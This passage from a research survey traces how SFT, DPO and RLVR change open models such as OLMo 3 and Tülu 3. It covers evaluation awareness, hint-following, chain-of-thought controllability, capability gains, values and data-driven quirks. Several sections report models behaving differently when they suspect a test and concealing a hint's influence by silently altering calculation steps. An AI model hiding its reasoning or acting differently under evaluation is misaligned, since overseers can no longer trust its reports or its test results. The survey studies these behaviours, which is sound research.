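| Think | 3.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |

At 32B, the size at which the forum study found the sharp drop, the rate doesn't fall at DPO in either run. At 7B, it falls in one run and stays level in the other. On SorryBench and StrongREJECT, two benchmarks of harmful requests, Feng and colleagues also found similar rates after SFT and DPO at 32B, and a much higher rate in OLMo 3.1 Think. At 32B, all three studies find an increase during RLVR, but only the forum study finds a drop at DPO.

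The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. Feng and colleagues counted only the model's suspicions that someone was testing it, not that the scenario was fictional. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt. A commenter on the forum study noted that in some of its examples, the model suspected a user of trying to trick it into misbehaving, which is reasonable when someone asks for something harmful. It is more worrying if a model behaves well because it has recognized a formal audit.

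*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) makes the related argument that awareness comes in several framings with different effects on behaviour, so a single total can mislead. DPO may have reduced suspicion of users without changing suspicion of audits. Sorting the forum study's published responses by framing would test this.

### Whether awareness changes refusals

The model refuses more often in responses with a remark, but this could be because some prompts make both remarks and refusals more likely. Suppose the model refuses prompt A 90% of the time and prompt B 30% of the time, whether or not it makes a remark. If it makes a remark in 50% of its responses to A and 10% of its responses to B, it will refuse in 80% of the responses with a remark and about 51% of the others, a gap of 29 points even though the remarks have no effect.

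The forum study removed this confound by comparing responses to the same prompt. Among Fortress prompts that produced both kinds of response, the difference in refusal rates varied widely between checkpoints. The difference tended to grow during RLVR, but the variance was so high that this trend is uncertain. SFT had no clear effect.

Even within a prompt, a remark may result from caution rather than cause it. Another team tested this by editing the reasoning of eight open-weight models, adding remarks where there were none and deleting existing ones, then letting the models continue. The answers changed only slightly.

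### Following hints and concealing them

A chain of thought can also reveal or hide that a model took its answer from a hint in the prompt. Dhoot tested this on OLMo 3's base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints with 100 multiple-choice questions that the base model could often answer. Each prompt included metadata that listed a wrong answer as correct. Dhoot sampled 20 responses per question at each checkpoint and recorded how often the model gave the planted answer. A judge model then counted how many of the responses with the planted answer concealed the hint's influence.

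The base model followed the hint about a tenth of the time. It had the highest concealment rate, but mostly because it repeated the question at length or wrote no reasoning. The SFT model followed the hint almost twice as often and had the lowest concealment rate, 43%. In about half of the cases, it worked out the right answer, pointed out that the metadata gave a different one, and then answered with the metadata's version. After DPO, the model followed the hint slightly less often but concealed it more than half the time, often by changing a step of the calculation, without saying so, to reach the hinted answer. RLVR brought the follow rate to its lowest level and left the concealment rate about the same.

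The increase in concealment at DPO may look worse than it is, because the rate covers only responses that followed the hint. Suppose that 20 of 100 SFT responses follow the hint and 43% of those, or 8.6, conceal it. If DPO trains the model to stop following the hint in three of the cases where it would have openly acknowledged it, 17 responses still follow the hint and the same 8.6 conceal it. The concealment rate rises to 51%, although no response has become less honest. The share of all responses that conceal a hint would be a better measure. Still, the altered calculations suggest that something else changed too.

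Dhoot also compared answers given with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning helped the models resist the hint at every stage except DPO, where it made no significant difference. The pattern across stages was similar on a smaller set of 60 science questions.

### Control over the chain of thought

A model that could control its reasoning could leave out any sign that it suspects a test or is relying on a hint. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues call this ability chain-of-thought controllability and measure it by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as not to use the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics problem. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 5% of the time. Models follow them much better in their final answers.

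One of the team commented on the work that their results show controllability falling with more RLVR steps. If this also holds for OLMo 3, RLVR makes the model mention tests more often and makes it less able to leave out such remarks when told to.

A model may score low on controllability even if it is able to control its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) traces part of OLMo 3.1 32B Think's low score to the way it opens almost every chain of thought with "Okay". The model may have learned this opening from its teachers during SFT. Measuring the opening's frequency and the controllability score at each stage checkpoint would show whether they change together.

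### Awareness in the activations

All of these rates come from judges reading text, so they can't show whether a model recognized a test without mentioning it. They also can't show whether RLVR changed the model's internal representations or only its written output.

Heidari and colleagues looked for an internal signal of evaluation awareness using 16 pairs of short prompts. In one pair, for example, the model is told in one prompt that it is talking to a real user and in the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, they computed a difference-in-means direction from these pairs and tested whether it separated real user conversations from MASK prompts. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of all six models tested, including OLMo 3 Think at 7B and 32B. User conversations and benchmark prompts also differ in topic and length, so the score may partly reflect those differences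 rather than evaluation awareness.

OLMo 3's base models already partly separate the two kinds of prompt, and SFT improves the separation. The directions after SFT, DPO and RLVR have cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's direction. SFT therefore sets this direction and the later stages preserve it, much as with the refusal direction in OLMo 2. At 32B, remarks became more frequent between DPO and the Think model, while the direction hardly changed.

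RLVR may have made the model more likely to state a suspicion that it already represented. Alternatively, the direction may represent something other than that suspicion. The 16 pairs state outright who is speaking, whereas a model given a harmful request has to infer that the request may be a test.

The direction does not predict which responses will contain a remark. In the 7B Think model, its strongest rank correlation at any layer was 0.159, compared with 0.124 for random directions. The small gap between these values is better evidence than the low correlation itself, because remarks are so rare that even a perfect predictor would score only about 0.31.

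Steering toward the evaluation side still produced more remarks. It raised the judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by up to 0.7 in the 7B Think model and 0.2 in the 32B one. Heidari and colleagues write in their summary that the effect of steering grows with each training stage, but this is true only at 7B. At 32B, the base model responded most strongly.

Feng and colleagues compared each neuron's activation in sentences that voice a suspicion with its activation in the rest of the same chain of thought, measuring the difference in standard deviations. (A neuron here is one entry of the activations inside an MLP block.) From SFT to OLMo 3.1 Think, the number of neurons with a difference above 1 increased, as did the average difference among the most selective neurons. RLVR may have strengthened the internal signal, but it may also have made the wording of sentences that voice suspicion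 more uniform, which would also widen the difference. Feng and colleagues caution that their method can pick up neurons that respond to low-level features of the text.

Holding 5,000 of these neurons, out of nearly 1.8 million, at neutral values cut the rate of remarks to 1.4% or less in every model tested. In QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result from Anthropic, in which suppressing features for fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to fewer remarks and more misaligned behaviour. These results suggest that models behave better because they suspect a test, although intervening on awareness may also disturb the refusal mechanism directly.

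Feng and colleagues estimated how much each route contributes in QwQ-32B. The missing remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, and may have explained none of it. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to the refusal direction. The remaining 39–47% is an upper limit on the effect of unspoken awareness, because it also includes other internal changes. Repeating the analysis on OLMo 3's DPO and RLVR checkpoints would show whether reinforcement learning strengthened the connection between suspicion and refusal as well as the suspicion itself.

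## What reinforcement learning changes in features and geometry

In OLMo 3 32B Think, reinforcement learning made the model comment more often on being tested, while its internal direction for evaluation awareness hardly moved. This would make sense if reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model does things it could already do. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR also creates new abilities. Most of their evidence comes from counting correct answers, but a few studies have examined the models' internals.

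### New abilities or more reliable old ones

The usual measure is pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions, as in this imaginary test with two problems:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
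|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training nearly triples the score for a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve problem B at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern in a real run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training went on. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 helped a little, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$. Adding a penalty on divergence from the starting model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although the penalty might have been expected to protect rare solutions.

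*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the loss in problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer. In the paper's idealized model, training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples the right one.

A model trained with RLVR learns nothing from problems on which every response in a group fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems on which the model most needs a new way of reasoning. The paper tests for a new ability by checking whether the model can solve previously unsolved problems with the same large number of attempts.

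By that test, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that RLVR does add something. The study took problems that the base model had failed 256 times and retested them after each pass through the training data. Some became solvable, although the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. But a model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and a 23% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 without any further training. The number of newly solved problems therefore needs to be compared with the number the base model solves in a second round of 256 attempts.

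Guessing also distorts pass@$k$. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a set share of attempts succeed, which penalizes models that guess. The length of training may matter too. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reviews work by Liu and colleagues, who argue that prolonged reinforcement learning keeps the trained model ahead of the base model even at large $k$.

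In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain depends on a few word choices. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which uses the group-based advantages described earlier, and pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the responses, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Within 256 attempts, the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

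The base model can evidently carry out most steps of a solution once something steers it onto the right path. But the trained model supplied about 250 tokens per mixed response, or 4% of the average 6,217. When the team kept the opening and inserted the base model's most likely tokens at the points of disagreement, pass@1 reached only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's tokens. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to make choices that it didn't reliably make before. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

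### Fixed-SAE Track

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in a model's features. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations pooled from the starting model and every checkpoint of a reinforcement learning run, then freezes it. Because the pool includes the later checkpoints, the SAE can learn features that the starting model lacked, which an SAE trained only on that model would miss.

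Let $z_{i,f}^{(t)}$ be the strength of feature $f$ on example $i$ at checkpoint $t$. The feature's drift is the change in its mean strength over $N$ examples from the start to the final checkpoint $T$:

$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{i,f}^{(T)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{i,f}^{(0)}$$

The checkpoints come from the team's own training runs on small Qwen2.5 models, not from a released pipeline. In the main run, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The paper calls this starting model the base model, but it had already been post-trained, so the main results describe what further reinforcement learning does to an assistant.

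Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed much. Those that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the delimiters around LaTeX formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. Those that weakened respond to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. The change was concentrated near the output, with the largest drift rising from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

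Features for formatting also grew most in the 3B and 7B models. The drifts were moderately correlated across four training algorithms (average rank correlation 0.42). The algorithms GRPO and REINFORCE were more consistent in which features weakened than in which grew.

However, the dictionary leaves about 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the start and 54% at the end, so it would miss any change confined to that part. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but they give no results from it.

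*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares features during SFT and reinforcement learning and also finds few new ones under reinforcement learning. Many of the features most specific to the SFT model appeared early and stayed, while the leading features under reinforcement learning kept changing. This is consistent with the early burst in Fixed-SAE Track, because the total strengthening can slow while the ranking of features keeps shifting.

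### Where the 80% comes from

Du and colleagues then added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations and scored its answers in three ways. The strict score counts correct answers inside the wrapper required for the reward, such as a pair of answer tags. The format-blind score counts correct answers with or without the wrapper. The wrapper rate measures how often the model uses the wrapper, whether or not the answer is correct.

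| | Strict | Format-blind | Wrapper rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems. On the format-blind score, the starting model solved 33 of them, the steered model 40 and the trained model 37. Chance could easily produce differences this small. On the strict score, the counts were 6, 23 and 21.

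The strict score is roughly the product of the other two, so we can estimate how much of its rise comes from the wrapper. The product is $0.275 \times 0.092 \approx 0.025$ for the starting model and $0.308 \times 0.533 \approx 0.164$ after training. If the model had learned to use the wrapper without solving any more problems, the product would be $0.275 \times 0.533 \approx 0.147$. The wrapper alone explains almost nine-tenths of the rise. In one example, the starting model reached the correct answer, 7, but scored zero because it left off the tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

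Du and colleagues report in their abstract that steering recovers around 80% of the performance gain from training, and they conclude that reinforcement learning mostly elicits capabilities the model already has. The 80% figure can't be derived from any table in the paper. On the strict score, steering adds 0.142 and training adds 0.125, so steering recovers 114% of the gain. Both percentages overstate how much reasoning steering recovers, because nearly all of the gain is in formatting. The experiment shows that these features control the format of an answer, but it provides little evidence about whether training elicited a hidden ability to reason, because this short training run barely improved the format-blind score.

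### Gains beyond formatting

Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the format-blind score was 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the starting model in this comparison, and the wrapper rate was 0.983. If the test again had 120 problems, the trained model solved 13 more than the starting model. This looks like some real improvement in reasoning, though its size is uncertain with so few problems.

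Du and colleagues also took 29 grade-school problems that the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. About 24% of its single attempts were right, far too many to explain by guessing. Training made existing solutions more reliable on these problems, but the test is weak evidence about harder ones.

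On easy problems, putting worked examples in a base model's prompt produced about 97% of the improvement that training did, but only about 36% on harder ones. On GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, the examples raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for the trained model without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%.

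A separate set of features seems to matter for arithmetic. Suppressing them in the trained 1.5B model lowered its format-blind accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while suppressing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model didn't reproduce the effect of training. Even when the team held them at a chosen strength, accuracy rose by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stay active throughout the trained model's responses but fade during the starting model's. They may indicate that a calculation is under way, in which case keeping them active wouldn't make the model perform it.

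### RankMe and the Tülu 3.1 checkpoints

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the 8B model of a released recipe, Tülu 3.1, which has the same three stages as Tülu 3. Instead of naming features, they measured how many directions the activations use. They recorded the last layer's vector at the final token of many texts and split the variance of these vectors among perpendicular directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, then

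$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The sum is the entropy of the shares, and taking the exponential turns it into an effective number of directions. The shares here come from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squared singular values of the matrix of activations. (Normalizing the singular values themselves, without squaring them, gives higher numbers.) Here are four cases, with the stable rank from the refusal section for comparison:

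| Shares of the variance | Stable rank | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 4 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.43 | 2.56 |
| 70%, 30%, 0%, 0% | 1.43 | 1.84 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.03 | 1.18 |

For the second row, the entropy is $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.94$, so RankMe is $e^{0.94} \approx 2.56$. Unlike the stable rank, RankMe differs between the two middle rows because it depends on all the shares.

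RankMe rose steadily during SFT and again during DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. Li and colleagues suggest that SFT expands the representation as the model learns individual examples. They note that DPO's loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used to train vision models, which also spread representations out. They reran Ai2's code with its original settings to get the curves within SFT and DPO, so those checkpoints may differ from Ai2's own.

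The Tülu models matched the pattern in the dispute over new abilities. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR beat the DPO model at pass@16. At pass@256, both the DPO model and intermediate RLVR checkpoints beat the fully trained one. RLVR started here from a model already trained with SFT and DPO, so the reversal can occur even when the starting point isn't a pretrained base model.

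Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, so they don't establish that compression caused the loss of rare solutions. RankMe weights directions by variance, which isn't the same as importance. In the base model of OLMo 2 7B, removing the ten directions with the most variance left accuracy on a science test almost unchanged (97.0% before and 96.6% after), while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. RankMe could also fall because a few directions grew while the others stayed the same. The stronger formatting features in Fixed-SAE Track might have this effect. Measuring RankMe and individual features on the same RLVR checkpoints would show whether they do.

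### Broader changes in internal activity

Fixed-SAE Track examined a handful of layers, but reinforcement learning may also change how a model's parts work together. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured the connections between the attention and MLP blocks. Each block reads the residual stream, so every pair of an earlier and a later block has a connection. If the earlier block contributes a vector $O$ to the later block's input $H$, the effect of removing that contribution on the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is approximately

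$$I(O,H) = -\nabla_H \mathcal{L} \cdot O$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every connection at once. The team compared four pairs of models of about 7B parameters, before and after training with PPO, GRPO or DPO, on mathematics questions that both models in a pair answered correctly. On the longest excerpts from GSM8K answers, the average size of the scores rose by 13% in DeepSeek-Math after GRPO and by 20% in Mistral after PPO, but fell by 1% in Qwen2.5 after DPO. The scores also became more varied after PPO and GRPO, while the changes after DPO were weaker or inconsistent.

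The team attributes the difference to sampling. PPO and GRPO train on responses the model has just produced, which exposes it to more varied lines of reasoning than a fixed set of preference pairs would. This is plausible, but only one of the four model pairs used DPO, and that pair also had a different starting model and different data. The loss behind the score is also calculated on each model's own answer, so some of the change may come from what the trained model writes. Running both models on the same text would remove that effect.

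More varied connections don't necessarily conflict with the falling RankMe in Tülu 3.1, because a model could use more of its connections and still produce final vectors that vary along fewer directions. RankMe measures how spread out the final vectors for different texts are, while the connection scores measure how much the blocks inside the model contribute.

### Recall in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 RL-Zero

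A model's outputs and its internal information can also change by different amounts. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested this with a simple memory task on released OLMo checkpoints. Each prompt lists several word pairs, such as "lock" with "balance" and "mutex" with "queue", adds distracting text, and then asks for one word's partner. The researchers recorded whether the model ranked the right partner first, and trained a probe to find that partner from the residual stream at the last token of the question.

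| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Failures out of 400 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 194 | 0.787 |
| SFT | 58 | 0.953 |
| DPO | 49 | Little further change |
| Final Instruct | 48 | Little further change |

Most of the improvement came between the base model and SFT, as with the refusal direction in the smaller OLMo 2 model. DPO and reinforcement learning added little.

By contrast, OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero-Code, trained by reinforcement learning alone, became less accurate with ten pairs in the prompt, falling from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps. The reward depends only on whether code works, so it gives the model no direct incentive to preserve this kind of recall. Ravulapalli and Chadha report no trend in the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint, which suggests that the model still held the information but used it less well.

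Another result in the same paper makes this less certain. Over training with a coding reward, the score of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a refitted probe fell to 0.792. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with the absence of a trend. The frozen probe's larger drop shows that the representation changed enough to make an old probe less useful, but the refitted probe's drop means that some of the information may also have become harder to read. The raw measurements behind the stage comparison and the RL-Zero results aren't in the public release, so outsiders can't yet check them.

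### What a gap between a probe and an output means

When a probe finds the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, it is easy to suppose that the model "knew" the answer and lost it on the way out. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose that the final state contains $Z$ exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z-2$:

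| Correct answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong half the time, while a probe of its state is always right. The scores still contain all the information needed to answer correctly, because the score for 1 is −1 whenever 1 is correct. The mistake comes from choosing the highest score. Finding out whether information disappears before the output requires comparing a probe of the final state with a probe of the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for the errors of a late checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B, another open model, and found no detectable difference.

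A gap between a probe and an output shows that some readout of the model's activations would do better than the model's own answer, but it doesn't show where the model's computation goes wrong.

Post-training can widen or narrow the gap between what probes can read from a model's internals and what the model answers. *Represented but misread* asked base and post-trained models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two groups well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, probes did almost perfectly in every model. Several base models answered poorly, and post-training fixed their answers.

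In the two models with stage checkpoints, the change in authorship judgments happened at SFT. To locate it within the model, the study copied internal states from one checkpoint into another. From the middle layers onward, copying the states at the question after the text transferred the change, but copying the states at the text itself didn't. Another experiment added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments about news texts to the fine-tuning data. Answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages, although the probes at the text positions changed little.

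## Values, response quirks and output diversity

Many questions people ask a chat model have no correct answer to reward or probe for. Advice on a teenager who won't study can lean toward discipline or the child's independence, and post-training affects which way a model leans. Sun, Conmy and Engels measured such leanings in OLMo 3 7B Instruct after each training stage in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* A "value" here is any consideration that shapes an answer, such as playfulness or respect for intellectual property.

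### Ranking a model's values

The team used an existing set of 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other without naming them. For each question, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample responses, seven per value, ranging from strongly opposed to the value (0) to strongly in favour of it (6). A judge model compares OLMo's response with these samples and scores it on both scales. If the response gets a 5 for independence and a 3 for discipline, independence wins that question.

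A Bradley-Terry model, the kind of model that also ranks chess players, turns these wins into one score $s$ per value:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a model chooses honesty over loyalty on three questions out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so the two values' scores differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If it chooses loyalty over luxury equally often, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, and it should choose honesty over luxury nine times out of ten. A single ranking describes a model well only if its choices follow this pattern.

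Value rankings often predict a language model's choices only loosely. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of statistical model, with an extra term for questions whose wording favours one side. Its rankings correctly predicted 88.1% of Grok 4's held-out choices but only 62.4% of o4-mini's, where guessing would give 50%.

### Safety-related values by stage

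Sun and colleagues ranked the values of the base model and of the Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. Including Think SFT let them isolate what Instruct SFT changed. The ranking changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during Think SFT, and least during reinforcement learning.

Values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma rose during SFT, because the base model mostly complies with harmful requests and the SFT data include sets of examples made to teach safe behaviour. These values fell again during DPO, although nobody designed the DPO data to reverse the rise. Values such as luxury and sexual freedom rose during DPO.

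The team suggests that reinforcement learning changed little because its rewards are verifiable and don't encode preferences. But a language model scores some of the responses in the Think branch, so this can't be the whole explanation if the Instruct branch's data are similar.

The order of the stages matters too. DPO might lower safety-related values only because SFT had just raised them, and one lineage can't show whether DPO would do the same from another starting point. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five routes, including SFT then DPO then reinforcement learning, and the same route with the last two stages swapped. Every stage before the last normally uses balanced data, so most models enter the last stage without a strong preference. *Value Drifts* (2025) measures how far and when a model's stance moves within each stage, during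 SFT and preference training of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models.

Which stage appears to change a model's preferences can also depend on how one measures them. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) tracks brand preferences through post-training in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. In OLMo 3 7B, its measure rose from 37% to 51% at DPO when calculated from the model's probabilities. When calculated from sampled answers, it rose only from 34% to 36% at DPO, then to 42% after reinforcement learning. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the measure rose at DPO under both methods.

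### Refusal as a confound

The team found a serious weakness in its own value test. For some values, the sample response most in favour of the value is usually a refusal. A model that declines to copy a protected text scores high on intellectual property rights, even if it would give those rights no weight elsewhere. A model that starts refusing less will therefore appear to have changed dozens of its values at once.

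The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of refusals among the sample responses most favourable to it. Across 12 frontier models, many value rankings correlated strongly with these scores. The correlation was positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

They then built a second test from questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't refuse, and included no refusals among the sample responses. Values with high refusal scores on the old test still tended to move together on the new one, although less closely. So the shift at DPO probably involves something broader than refusal, such as general caution, but the two are hard to separate. Adding the refusal direction to the DPO model and ranking its values again would show how much refusal alone controls the ranking.

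### Predicting the changes from the data

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict DPO's effect on values without training a model. As in the data attribution for sycophancy, they represent each preference pair by the difference between the SFT model's activations $\bar a$ on its two responses. For each value $v$, they compute a direction $u_v$ from the sample responses. The prediction for that value is the average dot product over the dataset:

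$$\hat\Delta_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\bar a(x_i, y_{c,i}) - \bar a(x_i, y_{r,i})\big)\cdot u_v$$

The size of $\hat\Delta_v$ means little by itself, because a value's direction may contain a component that almost any dataset would increase. Only the order of the 265 predictions is informative, and their Spearman correlation with the actual changes was 0.741.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that predicted only a drop in refusals would get the whole order right if every value moved in proportion to its refusal score. A longer write-up, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), calls its results on prediction "somewhat inconclusive" and reports that across many models the method only sometimes beats the refusal scores. That comparison unfairly favors the refusal scores, though, because using them requires already knowing whether refusals will rise or fall,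 which the method also predicts.

A random 1% of the data gave much the same predictions as all of it, so the signal must be spread thinly over the dataset, as it is for sycophancy. Examples with opposite effects also seem to cancel out. Fine-tuning the SFT model on the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, made it safer than fine-tuning it on the whole collection did.

DPO can make a model less safe even when the chosen responses in its training data are safer than the rejected ones. Training OLMo on HH-Harmless, an older preference dataset with this property, was predicted to make the model safer but made it less safe. The team attributes this to the chosen responses being far less safe than what the SFT model would have written. If neither response in a pair refuses, training on that pair does not directly reinforce refusal, so the loss can fall while refusals become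 less likely.

OLMo 3 Think remarks less often on being tested after DPO, and this puzzling drop may have the same cause. Neither result would be expected if only the contrast between the two teachers mattered. That theory works better when the preference pairs resemble what the model already writes.

Another experiment used 16,000 of OLMo's own preference pairs. The values shifted a little when the labels were in their normal order, and shifted more, toward refusal, when the labels were reversed. The researchers conclude that making the SFT model safer is easier than undoing its safety training. But some of the larger shift may come from the kind of damage that reversed labels did in the sycophancy experiments.

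### Accidental patterns in Tülu 3's SFT data

A ranking of 265 values is too coarse to trace to particular training examples, but odd habits are easier to trace because they often depend on a recognizable feature of the prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several such habits in Tülu 3 to its SFT data. Developers assemble these data from separate datasets, or chunks, each made to teach one kind of behaviour. Each chunk also has its own typical wording and formatting, and the model can learn to produce the behaviour in response to these features.

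The clearest example comes from CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of the prompts ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses deny that the person invented it. The trained Tülu 3 also denies true cases. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answers that he didn't.

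Two rules fit those 250 examples equally well: "deny it if the claim is false" and "deny it if the question has this form". Both give the same SFT loss, because none of the examples uses this form with a true claim. The second rule is also easier to apply, since it requires no knowledge of history.

Murray and colleagues tested this account by retraining the model. They varied the number of false questions with denials and added different numbers of true questions with ordinary answers. Removing false questions made the model deny fewer true facts, as did adding true questions. It still rejected over 90% of the false ones in every run. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot lowered the rate of wrong denials further, so the general training in pushing back had made them more likely.

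In other cases the accidental signal was vocabulary or notation:

| Feature of the prompt | Behaviour | Pattern in the SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Writes code nobody asked for | 85% of about 2,000 uses of the word are in one coding dataset |
| LaTeX formulas | Invents the output of a mathematics tool | In one dataset, 23% of prompts have LaTeX and 65% of responses use the tool |
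| A mathematics problem in two numbered parts | Ends with "I hope it is correct" | 93% of such examples end that way |
| A question about who made another AI model | Credits Ai2 | 220 prompts teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it |

To find such patterns, the team had a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a bad response, a program finds the 1,000 training descriptions closest to what went wrong and counts the kinds of prompt they came with. For unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 came with prompts that used formal vocabulary. A feature that is common throughout the data would also get a high count, so the count can only suggest a cause. Retraining confirmed the suspected cause for the inventions and for the closing phrase, which disappeared entirely when the team deleted it from the data.

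These habits can distort benchmark scores. The researchers restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, which call for one-word answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2 7B, which had different training data, hardly changed.

Short prompts are better for studying such a habit inside the model, because putting a few unrelated exchanges before the invention question made Tülu 3 deny fewer true facts. Even examples of denials lowered the rate. A natural first step would be to use the truthfulness direction, which hardly changes during Tülu 3's SFT, to test whether the model still represents the claim about Franklin's invention as true while denying it.

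### Quirks after DPO and RLVR

Murray and colleagues followed three of these habits through the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B: very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, code without an introduction after the phrase "Write a Python function", and a particular solution format for mathematics problems with long framing stories. At each checkpoint they added the triggering feature to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the behaviour appeared. DPO and RLVR never removed the behaviour. They strengthened it in some cases and weakened it in others, and the team found no rule that predicted which would happen.

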